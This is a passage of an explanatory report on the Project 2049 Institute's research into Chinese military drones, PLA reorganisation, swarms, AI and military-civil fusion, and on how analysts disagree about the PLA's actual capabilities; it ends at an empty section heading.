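# The Project 2049 Institute on Chinese military drones, artificial intelligence and military-civil fusion

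## The institute, the Chinese military and the terms needed

The Project 2049 Institute is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that studies Asian security, especially the Chinese military, largely from public sources in Chinese. It renamed itself the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security on 30 April 2025. Its best-known work on drones is Easton and Hsiao's *The Chinese People's Liberation Army's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Project* (2013), a study of the headquarters, universities, companies and military units behind the drones of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Easton and Hsiao argued that drones could become critical to China's long-range precision strikes.

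Since they wrote, the PLA has abolished the two headquarters departments at the top of their organisational chart, and Chinese military planners now write about artificial intelligence as the basis of the next kind of war.

### The institute and its people

Randall Schriver and Mark Stokes founded the Project 2049 Institute in January 2008. The year 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic of China, and the founders said they aimed to guide decision makers towards a more secure Asia by the middle of the century. On the institute's *About Us* page, which dates from about 2024, the staff described their purpose more bluntly as "promoting American values and security interests in the Indo-Pacific region". Its successor, the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security, says on its *Who we are* page that it wants to help the United States "compete, and win" against China. Research from an openly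 American point of view can still be right. That point of view matters more for the institute's judgements about Chinese intentions than for its lists of offices and factories, which anyone who reads Chinese can check against the footnotes.

The institute has disclosed that it received grants and contracts from the US government, "like-minded governments", charitable foundations, major corporations and individual donors. Its *About Us* page gives no names or amounts, so readers cannot tell from it who paid for the work on drones. The institute described itself as independent and non-partisan, and said its views did not officially represent those of its contributors.

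In its press release on the name change, *Introducing the Institute for Indo-Pacific Security* (2025), the institute promised more work on allies, economic security, and defence and emerging technology. It kept the old name for its programme on China, Taiwan and the PLA. The institute appears to be active in 2026, since its website carries undated items on the Iran war and a Trump-Xi summit. Schriver is its chairman. Its president, John Gastright, is a former State Department official who was once special assistant to Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state. The studies the institute features under *Our Work* cover foreign aid, nuclear deterrence, South Korea's space industry and similar matters, and none is about drones.

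Five people matter for the story of the drone research, and most of them have also worked in or for the US government.

- Randall Schriver held senior posts on East Asia at the State Department and was a founding partner of Armitage International, a consulting firm. He left the institute's leadership for the Pentagon, where he was the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the Indo-Pacific. He held that post from early January 2018 until the end of 2019, by the dates in his Institute for Indo-Pacific Security biography.
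- Mark Stokes served 20 years in the US Air Force, including a posting as military attaché in Beijing, and ran the China, Taiwan and Mongolia desk in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He was then Taiwan country manager for Raytheon International, part of a large American missile maker. He testified repeatedly to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, according to the USCC's *Mr. Mark Stokes*. He is now the institute's executive director emeritus.
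- Ian Easton came to the institute after some two years at the Center for Naval Analyses, where he translated and analysed Chinese material for the US Navy and other government sponsors. The U.S. Naval War College lists him as an associate professor in its China Maritime Studies Institute. He is also a senior non-resident fellow of the renamed institute.
- L.C. Russell Hsiao edited *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, from October 2007 to July 2011. He was a senior research fellow at Project 2049 when the drone study appeared, and later became executive director of the Global Taiwan Institute, a post he no longer holds.
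- Ian McCaslin wrote the institute's other publication on drones. McCaslin (2017), in *Red Drones Over Disputed Seas*, gave sailors and pilots a field guide to four Chinese models that they might meet over the East and South China Seas. By 2019 he was a contract researcher at the US National Defense University, whose publisher, NDU Press (2019), issued a book on Chinese military reform for which he co-wrote the chapter on the navy.

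The institute appears to have published no study devoted to military AI or to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military industry. The evidence on both subjects comes mainly from other organisations.

### How the PLA was organised in 2013, and what replaced it

The Central Military Commission, a body of party leaders and generals chaired by Xi Jinping, heads the PLA. In 2013 it ran the armed forces through four general departments, two of which were the most involved with drones.

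The General Staff Department handled joint operations, which involve more than one service. Several of its branches had an interest in unmanned aircraft. Its Second Department collected and analysed intelligence and helped decide what sensors a drone should carry. Its Fourth Department dealt with radar and electronic warfare, which involves jamming and deceiving enemy electronics. Its training department oversaw a research institute that bought unmanned helicopters. The General Armament Department managed the development and purchase of weapons. Its working group of drone experts, drawn largely from universities, advised the leadership on research funding, technology and industrial policy.

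The services sat below the two general departments, the General Staff and the armament department. If the Second Artillery, the PLA's missile force, wanted a drone to find ships for its missiles, its headquarters would, by Easton and Hsiao's account, submit the requirement through both departments. The General Staff would fit it into the needs of the joint force, and the armament department's experts would advise on whether and how to develop the aircraft. Easton and Hsiao hedge parts of this with "appears" and "probable" because they were reconstructing a closed bureaucracy from published fragments.

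Xi dismantled the system within a few months. At the end of 2015 the Second Artillery became the Rocket Force, a full service alongside the army, navy and air force. In January 2016 the Central Military Commission replaced the four general departments with 15 smaller bodies that answer to it directly. According to Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019) in *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*, nearly every part of the PLA got new superiors, new duties or different subordinate units.

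The reformers also created something new, the Strategic Support Force, to bring space, cyber and electronic operations under one commander. It took in the General Staff's Third Department, which intercepted communications and spied on computer networks, together with other specialist units that had shared little with one another. The experiment lasted just over eight years. On 19 April 2024 the PLA disbanded the force and put three others in its place:

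- the Information Support Force, which runs the military's data networks;
- the Cyberspace Force;
- the Aerospace Force, which is responsible for military space operations.

Chinese officials presented the break-up as a step towards a modern force structure, but *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, attributes it to old barriers between departments that had survived inside the new force and to Xi's desire for closer control after a run of corruption cases in military procurement. Earlier Japanese research supports the first explanation, having found overlapping and separate work in the force's space and network departments. The link to corruption is conjecture. The force's former commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view, but the authorities have not confirmed why.

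The table matches the older names to their main successors. Few offices moved intact, so the right-hand column shows where most of each office's work went.

| Older name | Work relevant to drones | Main successor |
|---|---|---|
| General Staff Department | Joint command and joint requirements | Joint Staff Department (2016) |
| General Staff Second Department | Intelligence, including requirements for sensors | Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department |
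| General Staff Third and Fourth Departments | Interception of signals; electronic warfare | Strategic Support Force, then mainly the Cyberspace Force (2024) |
| General Armament Department | Research, development and purchasing | Equipment Development Department (2016) |
| Second Artillery | Missile strikes and the targeting they need | Rocket Force (end of 2015) |
| Strategic Support Force (created after the 2013 study) | Space, cyber and electronic operations | Information Support Force, Cyberspace Force and Aerospace Force (2024) |

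Drones have moved with the offices, and outsiders cannot always tell where they went. The WZ-7 is a large reconnaissance drone that can reach 18,000 metres and fly for ten hours. It can carry equipment that supplies targeting data for anti-ship ballistic missiles, which need outside sensors to find and follow a moving ship. *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (2025), published in the US Army bulletin Red Diamond, tentatively links the WZ-7 to the new aerospace force, which did not exist in 2013.

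### Drones, swarms, autonomy, intelligentization and fusion

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, flown by a person over a radio link or by its own software. Military writers often use "unmanned aerial vehicle", or UAV, for the aircraft and "unmanned aircraft system", or UAS, for the aircraft plus its ground station, operators and communications. The BZK-005, a typical Chinese example, is a propeller aircraft with two tail booms, made for long flights at medium altitude. Beihang University in Beijing is responsible for it. Easton and Hsiao listed it in 2013, McCaslin taught sailors to recognise it in 2017, and the PLA still flies it around Taiwan and into the western Pacific. Janes' *China fields EW‐equipped BZK‐005 UAV variants for long‐range ELINT operations* (2026) gives new details of versions that collect radar and other electronic signals. New equipment can thus give an old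 airframe a new military use, which a count of models would miss.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. If an air force sends fifty decoys along fixed routes to confuse enemy radar, they are not a swarm, because if ten are lost, the other forty don't adjust to fill the gaps. In a swarm, the remaining forty would divide the work among themselves again. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, says the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how AI could let a single command post coordinate dozens of drones at once.

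Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without moment-to-moment human control, and it comes in degrees. A drone that flies home by itself after losing its radio link has a little. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that China bought in the 1990s, has more. It circles over an area, detects the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it without an operator approving that particular target. But Harpies are not a swarm, because each one operates alone, and they do not need modern AI. People easily confuse autonomy, swarming and AI, and a report of an "AI drone swarm" may contain evidence of only one of them.

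"Intelligentization" is an awkward translation of *zhinenghua*, the PLA's term for remaking warfare around artificial intelligence. In Chinese doctrine it follows mechanization, which gave armies engines and armour, and "informatization", which connected them through data networks. When a drone films a ship, an informatized force sends the pictures over a network to a headquarters, where an officer finds the ship and decides what to do. In an intelligentized force, software would recognise the ship, predict its course and propose which unit should fire. The stages overlap. The Takshashila Institution notes that observers have described the PLA for two decades as half mechanized and half informatized. The work on AI therefore began before the networks it depends on were complete.

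Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian and military research, industry and talent serve each other. The V750, an unmanned helicopter, is an early example of the overlap this policy encourages. A state aircraft company in Xi'an developed it for civilian and army use, and possibly for the navy. Easton and Hsiao found that the participants in the project included a Chinese helicopter manufacturer, an institute of a state electronics group and an American firm, Brantly International. When Xi founded the PLA's Information Support Force in 2024, he also called for closer fusion of military and civilian information resources.

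### Where analysts disagree

Analysts disagree about whether published plans become usable forces. Chinese military authors publish a great deal, and researchers who work from open sources see the writing before they see the equipment. Before a weapon described in a military journal can work in war, developers have to build a prototype, and the PLA has to buy the weapon, train crews in a unit and hold exercises against an opponent who jams the radio links. Many projects stop before then. By 2013 Chinese developers had produced more than 50 drone designs, and the PLA appeared to be paying for only a few of the best. According to ISW, the PLA decided in 2021 that it could aim to overtake the United States in drone swarms, even though it judged its own drone technology inferior overall. That decision is good evidence of what the PLA wants, but evidence of what it can do has to come from deliveries,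 units and exercises.

The other dispute is over how much civilian technology reaches the PLA. China's commercial drone companies have invested heavily in AI-enabled swarms, and ISW treats them as contributors to military development through military-civil fusion. But a company that demonstrates a swarm has not necessarily sold it to the armed forces, and a government policy directing firms to cooperate does not prove that they do, or that the PLA can use what they offer. Some analysts consider the policy and the firms' skills reason enough for concern, while others want to see a contract, a shared laboratory or a part inside a weapon. The choice of standard affects which Chinese companies and universities the United States should cut off from its technology.

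## The 2013 study's case that China was building drones for long-range strike

Easton and Hsiao argued that drones might become the "critical enabler" of Chinese precision strikes up to 3,000 kilometres from the coast, roughly the distance to the American bases on Guam. They mainly meant missile strikes rather than bombing by drones. China Brief's *China Channels Billy Mitchell* reported that by early 2013 China had partially tested the DF-21D, a ballistic missile for attacking aircraft carriers, and had deployed it in small numbers. Such a missile is of little use unless someone can find its target. In *China's Evolving Conventional Strategic Strike Capability*, Stokes (2009) had warned that the missile, together with a maritime surveillance network, would make American carrier aircraft less effective. Easton and Hsiao expected drones to be part of that network.

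### Who orders, builds and flies the drones

The Second Artillery, the air force and the navy sent their requirements for drones up through the General Staff and the General Armament Department. The armament department's panel of drone experts advised the leadership on how to spend research money that the members' own institutes could use, a conflict of interest that Easton and Hsiao don't mention. The panel's director, Weng Zhiqian, was a senior official of Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, home of China's largest drone institute, and other members helped to run the drone institutes there and at Beihang.

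Easton and Hsiao sorted the most successful designs into four types of mission:

- **Reconnaissance.** These drones carry cameras, receivers that pick up radio and radar signals, or synthetic aperture radar, which makes images through cloud and at night. Chinese authors put heavy emphasis on finding and tracking American carriers for long-range missiles. The same drones could check the damage afterwards.
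- **Precision strike.** This group includes armed drones and "anti-radiation" drones, which home in on radar transmitters. Decoys would fly with them to confuse the defenders.
- **Electronic warfare.** Chinese engineers discussed drones that would jam satellites, early-warning aircraft and the radars and communications of ships.
- **Data relay.** A drone high above the sea can pass signals between a command post on land and a missile beyond the horizon. One Chinese paper proposed drones as stand-ins for communications satellites that an enemy had destroyed.

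Only the strike drones would attack targets themselves. The rest would help missiles find their targets and get past the defences, so Easton and Hsiao could argue that a mostly unarmed fleet was being built for long-range strike.

Three universities had built drones for decades. Northwestern Polytechnical ran its institute as a company, ASN, with some 480 employees, more than 40 models to its name and, by its own account, 90 per cent of the Chinese market. Beihang had the BZK-005. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics made the Changkong target drones and unmanned helicopters. From about 2000 the state arms groups joined in:

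- The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) owned the Chengdu institute that designed the Yi Long, or Wing Loong, which observers compared to the American Predator. Its Shenyang institute was responsible for large combat drones, including old J-6 fighters converted to fly without pilots.
- The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC) supplied the PLA with ballistic and cruise missiles. Its cruise missile academy set up a separate drone company in January 2013.
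- The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a maker of rockets and missiles, developed the CH-3, which could carry a small air-to-ground missile.
- The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation supplied sensors and jamming equipment.

The missile makers' interest in drones fits the argument about strike, since drones and cruise missiles use much of the same technology. But one would expect the same interest from any company with the right skills and a growing market.

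Easton and Hsiao found signs of drones in every service. The General Staff had a regiment or brigade at Shahe, in the northern suburbs of Beijing. The Second Artillery's reconnaissance group, also north of Beijing, had taken on a drone mission in 2001 or 2002. The air force appeared to have a brigade headquartered in Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, and at least two of its five groups may have flown converted J-6s. The navy had a regiment that they could not identify. Army divisions kept their drones in units euphemistically called "instrument reconnaissance companies". Easton and Hsiao thought it likely, though unconfirmed, that the General Staff and the Second Artillery controlled the high-flying, long-endurance aircraft needed for distant targets.

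### Evidence from a lawsuit, conferences and journals

Chinese drone units rarely publicize themselves, so Easton and Hsiao looked for them in documents written for other purposes. In 2008, a Chinese website published a debt dispute between a Beijing interior-decorating company and the General Staff's 55th Research Institute. Easton and Hsiao cite the case as evidence that the institute planned the Shahe drone regiment in about 2003 or 2004. It is better evidence than a company brochure because people arguing over a bill have no reason to exaggerate China's air power, but it dates only the unit's planning. Easton and Hsiao relied on a newspaper report of a drone crash in Hebei province in August 2011 to identify the unit's aircraft, and wrote only that the regiment "may be equipped" with the BZK-005.

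Easton and Hsiao used conference programmes and notices to help work out what particular officials did. A trade paper's report on a 2008 drone conference in Beijing mentioned Chen Gang, the deputy director of an equipment bureau in the General Staff's intelligence department. They took him to be one of the General Staff's leading authorities on drones and listed his bureau among the offices with a strong interest in them. They reasoned in the same way about Li Zehua, a bureau director in the electronic warfare department, and concluded that his bureau "probably" helped to set requirements for jamming drones. This evidence is weaker than the lawsuit. An official may go to a conference to learn, or because the organisers want a general staff officer on the programme, so his presence does not prove that his office can order anything.

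Easton and Hsiao also used the affiliations printed beside authors' names in Chinese technical journals. When engineers at the air force's university in Xi'an published a method for one crewed aircraft to assign targets to a group of combat drones, they inferred that air force engineers had begun to explore the idea. That inference is safe, especially since a national high-technology programme had funded the work. Their evidence about individual missile units is weaker. They list one unit in Zhejiang province as a possible drone unit partly because of an article about how a drone might dodge a missile, and in an endnote they associate the unit with psychological operations, drones, "or both".

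Easton and Hsiao label that identification speculative and qualify several others with "possibly". Later researchers were not much more certain. The National Interest's *Inside the Secret World of Chinese Drones*, a reprint of research from 2016, includes two missile brigades that match entries on the 2013 list, but still describes both as only "possibly equipped with UAVs".

### How many drones China had

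The study gives two totals that seem hard to reconcile. According to Easton and Hsiao, the PLA had over 280 drones in service in mid-2011, while ASN alone had delivered more than 1,500. The lower figure comes from a July 2011 report by Taiwan's defence ministry, and the higher one from ASN's website.

The two figures measure different things. Taiwan's ministry counted aircraft in service at one time, while ASN added up its deliveries over half a century. ASN's total includes target drones, which gunners and missile crews try to shoot down, and other aircraft that will have crashed or worn out. Hsu, Murray and colleagues (2013) repeated the 1,500 figure in *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but added that most of these drones were small, short-range and tactical. They also warned that developers with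 university connections may overstate their achievements to attract buyers or investors.

It is also uncertain whether the figure of 280 covers the whole fleet. Elsa Kania and Kenneth Allen wrote in China Brief (2016) that the air force alone was using 280 drones at the beginning of 2011, citing a 2014 paper by Easton. If they are right, the whole fleet was larger than the 2013 study implies. They added that nobody had an authoritative estimate of the total. Neither figure shows how many drones could follow a carrier far out at sea, which is the number that matters most for Easton and Hsiao's argument.

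### Why the missiles needed long-range drones

A carrier steaming at 30 knots covers about nine kilometres in ten minutes and 55 in an hour. If a satellite photographs it and then passes out of view, the position soon becomes too old to aim at. Radars on the Chinese coast that bounce signals off the upper atmosphere can detect ships at great distances but locate them only roughly. A drone can stay near the carrier, report the ship's position while the missile crew prepares to fire, and then send corrections.

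Easton and Hsiao reasoned that for this job the PLA would need drones with a range of at least 2,000 kilometres and possibly as much as 3,000. They show no calculation, but the figures could describe a round trip. Analysts usually put the DF-21D's range at about 1,500 kilometres, and a drone that flies 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres out to sea and returns covers 2,000 to 3,000, before any allowance for time spent searching. If Easton and Hsiao instead meant the distance a drone could reach in one direction, it could find carriers before they came within range of the missile. The 3,000-kilometre radius in their introduction suggests this more ambitious reading.

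Few Chinese drones of the time could do either. In the table, the WZ-5's figures, the BZK-005's range and each aircraft's status come from Hsu and colleagues. The other figures come from Easton and Hsiao.

| Drone | Reported range | Reported endurance | Status in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASN-209 | 200 km | 10 hours | In service with the navy |
| WZ-5 | 2,500 km | 3 hours | In service since about 1981 |
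| BZK-005 | 2,400 km | 40 hours | In service |
| CH-3 | 2,400 km | 12 to 15 hours | Unclear |
| ASN-229A | 2,000 km | 20 hours | Prototype |
| WJ-600 | 2,100 km | Not given | Shown at air shows |

The BZK-005 was the only aircraft known to be in service that had both the range and the endurance to search for a ship and stay with it. There seem to have been few of them. In 2015 an analyst using satellite images found at least three stationed near the East China Sea, Kania and Allen reported in China Brief. More than 90 per cent of the Chinese drones in service were variants of the short-range ASN-209, according to a May 2013 article in the Taipei Times. The PLA may well have wanted a drone fleet for targeting carriers, but in 2013 it had at most begun to build one.

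### The attack on a carrier

The best-known passage of the study describes how Chinese military authors imagined drones and missiles attacking an American carrier group together:

1. Decoy drones arrive first and imitate an air raid. American pilots and escort ships fire their long-range missiles at them and run short.
2. Electronic warfare drones follow. Some jam radars and communications, and anti-radiation drones dive into the early-warning radars.
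3. At the same time, armed drones launch anti-ship missiles or crash into the ships themselves.
4. Other drones relay guidance to cruise and ballistic missiles fired from land, which arrive when the defenders have fewer missiles left and cannot see or communicate properly.

Easton and Hsiao call these formations "swarms", by which they mean large groups of drones with different jobs. The attack depends on precise timing, which human planners could arrange in advance, and the drones would not have to coordinate among themselves. More than a decade later, the PLA was still testing swarms whose drones do coordinate among themselves, according to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025).

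The scenario is a composite. Its endnote lists a dozen Chinese articles and conference papers from 2002 to 2011, some by authors at naval academies and others by people whose employers Easton and Hsiao could not establish. Easton and Hsiao cite a 2010 missile-journal article by Qin Zhilong and Wang Hua for the decoys, the jamming, the combination of jamming and strike, and the attack as a whole. Its title begins "The Notional Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles". As "notional" suggests, the article was a proposal, and it does not show that any headquarters adopted the idea.

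The articles show that naval academies and defence institutes had worked on parts of the problem for years, sometimes with state research grants. The navy had also begun to practise one part in 2011, when its South Sea Fleet started training with drones that relayed communications over long distances. Easton and Hsiao cite no exercise in which the PLA combined all the parts of the attack.

The study's evidence also has a gap between a drone's sighting of a ship and the launch of a missile. The study describes, in careful wording ("most likely", "probably"), a joint command that would combine the drone's data with information from satellites and ground radars, then pass it to a centre that coordinates missile fire. Its only reference for this is "Sources available upon request", so outsiders cannot check the step on which the entire strike system depends.

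The 2013 study also advises scepticism about the name "Dark Sword" for a secret stealth drone, and it says only that the PLA "appears" to be fielding operational capabilities. Readers who remember only the burning carrier will think the study made a firmer claim than it did. Its evidence is good on the PLA's organisation and research interests, reasonable on the PLA's intentions, and thin on what the PLA's drone crews could do in a war.

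### Deniable attacks and protected air bases

Easton and Hsiao also worried about smaller incidents. Chinese drones would soon be monitoring disputed borders and waters, and their operators might take more risks because no pilot's life was at stake. Nobody knew how a government would react to a single drone attack that Beijing blamed on a technical fault or on hackers. Chinese leaders might order a "plausibly deniable" attack as a political signal and cause an unintended escalation.

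This part of the study reasons from incentives and has no Chinese sources behind it. In a case that became public in 2013, Chinese police had considered sending a drone with 20 kilograms of TNT against Naw Kham, a drug lord hiding in Myanmar whom they wanted for the murder of 13 Chinese sailors. According to the Taipei Times, the head of China's anti-narcotics bureau told state media that their superiors rejected the plan because they wanted him alive. The case fits the study's reasoning only partly, since police considered a drone strike across a border but their superiors held back and the government later discussed it openly.

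For the United States and its allies, Easton and Hsiao recommended closer cooperation on air and missile defence, starting with American air bases:

- at least one protective shelter for every fighter at five bases in Japan and on Guam;
- military engineers at every regional air base to repair runways quickly;
- underground quarters for pilots, with protected stores of fuel, spare parts and weapons;
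- large new air bases on the Pacific islands of Tinian and Wake;
- investment in directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, because interceptor missiles might cost too much in a long contest.

The attack they had just described was aimed at ships, and they acknowledged that their Chinese sources showed much less interest in using drones against targets on land. They then made an odd jump, saying it "seems logical" that the PLA could turn the same aircraft and tactics on other targets. That may be true, but shelters and runway repair make sense against any Chinese missile attack, with or without drones.

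### How others received the study

The aviation outlet FlightGlobal retold the attack on the carrier and presented the 280 drones as the study's own estimate, without mentioning Taiwan's defence ministry, but noted that the status of the DF-21D was unclear. It also added a detail of its own, that at the 2010 Zhuhai air show CASIC had displayed a mural of its WJ-600 drone attacking American destroyers and guiding missiles fired from the shore. The mural confirms that a Chinese arms maker was promoting the idea, but it doesn't show that the PLA had bought it.

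*Evaluating China's Anti-Ship Drone Swarms*, published on the website of CIMSEC, a centre for maritime security, suggested countering such an attack by spreading ships over a wider area and using guns or lasers instead of expensive missiles against cheap drones. It added that the Americans could jam or deceive the drones' control links. That would be a serious problem for the plan, because the last wave of missiles depends on relay drones working during electronic warfare. In April 2013 Yang Baokui, a Chinese drone designer, conceded that his country's drones still needed better digital links, according to the Taipei Times. In the same article Easton said that China seemed to be moving into "large-scale deployments", while the reporter noted that the aircraft had never been tested in battle and that China still trailed the United States and Israel.

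Hsu and colleagues published the most detailed outside examination of the argument that year. They agreed that long-range drones could help the PLA aim cruise missiles and the DF-21D at ships beyond the horizon, and that ASN dominated the Chinese market. Their agreement is not fully independent, because they cited Easton and Hsiao on electronic warfare and thanked Easton for comments on their paper.

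The 2013 study was more cautious about what the PLA could already do, calling its proficiency with drones and its success in integrating them with other forces unclear. It gave no total for the fleet because the available sources counted in different ways. None of Shenyang's advanced combat drones had entered service and, as far as the study could determine, neither had any drone from CASC or CASIC, the two missile and space groups. By one count it cited, about 93 per cent of known Chinese drone projects were for tactical aircraft, leaving few for the long-range and combat types that a campaign against distant carriers would depend on.

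## Whether plans for swarms and autonomy have become usable forces

In 2013, many of the drones that mattered to Easton and Hsiao's argument were prototypes or ideas in journal articles. The PLA now flies far more of them, and analysts disagree about whether the drones can coordinate among themselves, take orders from a pilot flying nearby, or guide a missile to a moving ship while an enemy jams the radio links. The Project 2049 Institute returned to Chinese drones in 2017 and then left most of these questions to others.

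### A field guide and a book on invasion

The four models in McCaslin's field guide differ greatly in size and range. The table is based on an account of the guide in the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site.

| Drone | What it is | Where the PLA flew it by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| S-100 | Small unmanned helicopter made by Schiebel, an Austrian firm; covers only small areas | East and South China Seas |
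| ASN-209 | Short-range drone launched from land | East China Sea only |
| BZK-005 | Surveillance drone launched from land | East and South China Seas |
| GJ-1 | Military drone better known as the Wing Loong I; can reach Japan in the north and Malaysia in the south | East and South China Seas |

A lookout can tell some of these drones apart by shape. The S-100 has a rotor, and the GJ-1 has a V-shaped tail. The ASN-209 and the BZK-005 both have twin tail booms, but the BZK-005 is much larger.

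McCaslin thought ordinary sailors needed this knowledge because drone sightings had become common and no international rules governed how to treat a drone over disputed water. China had seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and Chinese drones had allegedly buzzed Philippine navy ships. A crew that mistakes a small surveillance helicopter for an armed GJ-1 might shoot unnecessarily.

The guide covers aircraft that the PLA was already flying, so it is better evidence of use than the journal articles behind much of the 2013 study. It is evidence about the fleet's reach but not about swarms, since each of the four models can do its job alone. In 2017 the navy could not launch its larger drones from its only aircraft carrier. That limit may be easing. China's first amphibious assault ship built to carry drones began sea trials in late 2025, according to *China reveals 200 strong drone swarm*,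 an article on the technology website 3DTested.

In *The Chinese Invasion Threat* (2017), Easton wrote that drones would probably support both the first strikes and the landing in an attack on Taiwan, according to *Unmanned, Intangible, Silent Warfare* (2018), an article from the Center for a New American Security. This is a wider role than Easton and Hsiao had found in 2013, when their Chinese sources focused much more on ships than on land targets. The book's subject may explain part of the change, because an invasion of Taiwan would involve a landing. But Chinese authors moved in the same direction. In 2020, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that swarms would play "a pivotal role" in landings on islands.

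The institute appears to have published no paper or commentary, and held no event, devoted to military AI or autonomy since 2017.

### The case for a force that is nearly ready

Few analysts say outright that the PLA could already use an AI-directed swarm in battle. Those who think it is getting close point to the many separate signs that it is. Xi told the party congress in October 2022 to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Jacob Stokes (2024) (not Mark Stokes, who co-founded the institute) quoted that line in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He argued that AI is critical to China's strategy because finding an opponent's weak points during a battle requires processing more information, faster, than people can.

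*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, purchases, hardware and changes to its units. According to ISW, the PLA was already emphasising swarms before that war, as part of a "new military revolution".

*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, takes on the sceptics directly. It lists four of their arguments:

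- the PLA exists above all to protect the party's rule;
- political indoctrination and corruption must make it ineffective;
- Beijing is unlikely to attempt a landing on Taiwan;
- the PLA is not buying the weapons or doing the training that would make it the world's most powerful military.

The article replies that these arguments do not reflect how much the PLA has changed under Xi. This is a fair warning against judging today's force by its reputation in 2012. But it concerns the PLA as a whole, which could be serious about war without having mastered swarms.

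### The case that people and command lag behind the hardware

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the sceptical view in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They drew on documents and on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. They accept that China has improved "almost across the board", but don't think equipment turns into fighting ability by itself.

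Jones and colleagues describe several weaknesses that directly affect drone operations. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, and they think this could slow decisions and discourage initiative in a war. They expect trouble with joint operations, which every step of the 2013 scenario requires. They also doubt the PLA's ability to do "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding and attacking targets that weren't planned in advance, then checking the damage. One example is a carrier that changes course after the missile crew receives its position. Corruption may also have left the PLA with defective equipment and false training certificates.

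China has not fought a major war since its conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago. *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports the study's judgement that China did relatively poorly in that war. Even Chinese training lacks the "smell of gunpowder", a phrase Ma quotes from the study.

Jones and colleagues set out to look for weaknesses because they thought other analysts wrote too much about strengths. Their conclusions are mostly about what "could" or "likely" would happen. Operators who meet Chinese ships and aircraft in peacetime also don't see how the crews would behave in war. Still, this is a different kind of evidence from journals and air shows, and it concerns abilities that those sources can't demonstrate.

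The two camps also disagree, usually implicitly, about whether AI can make up for weak officers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that the PLA sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Such systems will reduce some of the problems described in *Peace Disease* if they work, but if officers have been falsifying their training records, software that learns from those records will reproduce the errors.

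### What Chinese authors write about swarms and AI

Timothy Ditter of CNA, the naval research organisation where Easton once worked, examined Chinese writings from about 2019 to 2024 in PLA professional journals, arms-industry technical journals and media controlled by the party or the PLA. His main finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms with an invasion or blockade of Taiwan in mind.

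The most detailed plan he describes comes from the 2020 article on landings, which divides the operation into three phases. During the crossing, swarms would spread out around the fleet to watch the enemy and the sea conditions. At the beach, they would lure and jam Taiwan's radars and attack hidden strongpoints. Once troops were ashore, drones would clear obstacles ahead of them, find targets for long-range fire and protect crewed aircraft. The same authors wrote that Chinese swarm research was still "in the theoretical research stage".

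By 2024 other PLA researchers were running computer simulations. Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, and colleagues modelled a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only unmanned systems. They combined high-flying reconnaissance drones, strike drones, smaller drones for close inspection and missiles that home in on radio transmitters. They reported that once the formation reached a certain size and variety, it could control the island and its waters and keep outside help away, and that adding more drones beyond that point did not necessarily help. But they described their high-flying drones as safe from most air defence missiles, and a simulation based on that premise is little guide to a fight with an opponent who can shoot them down.

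Chinese authors disagree about how good their own technology is. A 2023 article in *Weapon*, a magazine sponsored by the arms maker NORINCO, called China's progress on swarms "quite encouraging" compared with America's. A 2021 article said earlier Chinese research had concentrated on flying and controlling large formations, while the Americans had moved on to combat missions. Researchers on counter-drone warfare wrote in 2023 that a swarm whose communications are blocked becomes "limited or even useless". They were discussing enemy swarms, but Chinese ones would face the same problem.

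Chinese interest in teaming drones with crewed aircraft reflects such doubts about autonomy as much as mastery of it. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) found that the writers it surveyed worried that Chinese autonomous technology was too weak for drones to cope with unfamiliar situations or attacks. Many of them wanted human pilots to provide experience and initiative, alongside cheap drones that could be risked close to the target. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre whose work CNA draws on, found several versions of this idea in Chinese writings.

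In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. Many were about "kill chains", the steps from detecting a target to hitting it and assessing the result. The PLA's main newspaper ran one or two pieces a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of "instant kills". Writers in these publications also complained of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI.

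Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not match what PLA units do, so they also included publicly reported cases of AI use. The complaints also become outdated quickly. Probasco and colleagues call China's AI capabilities world-class, so the algorithms may improve before the commanders do.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

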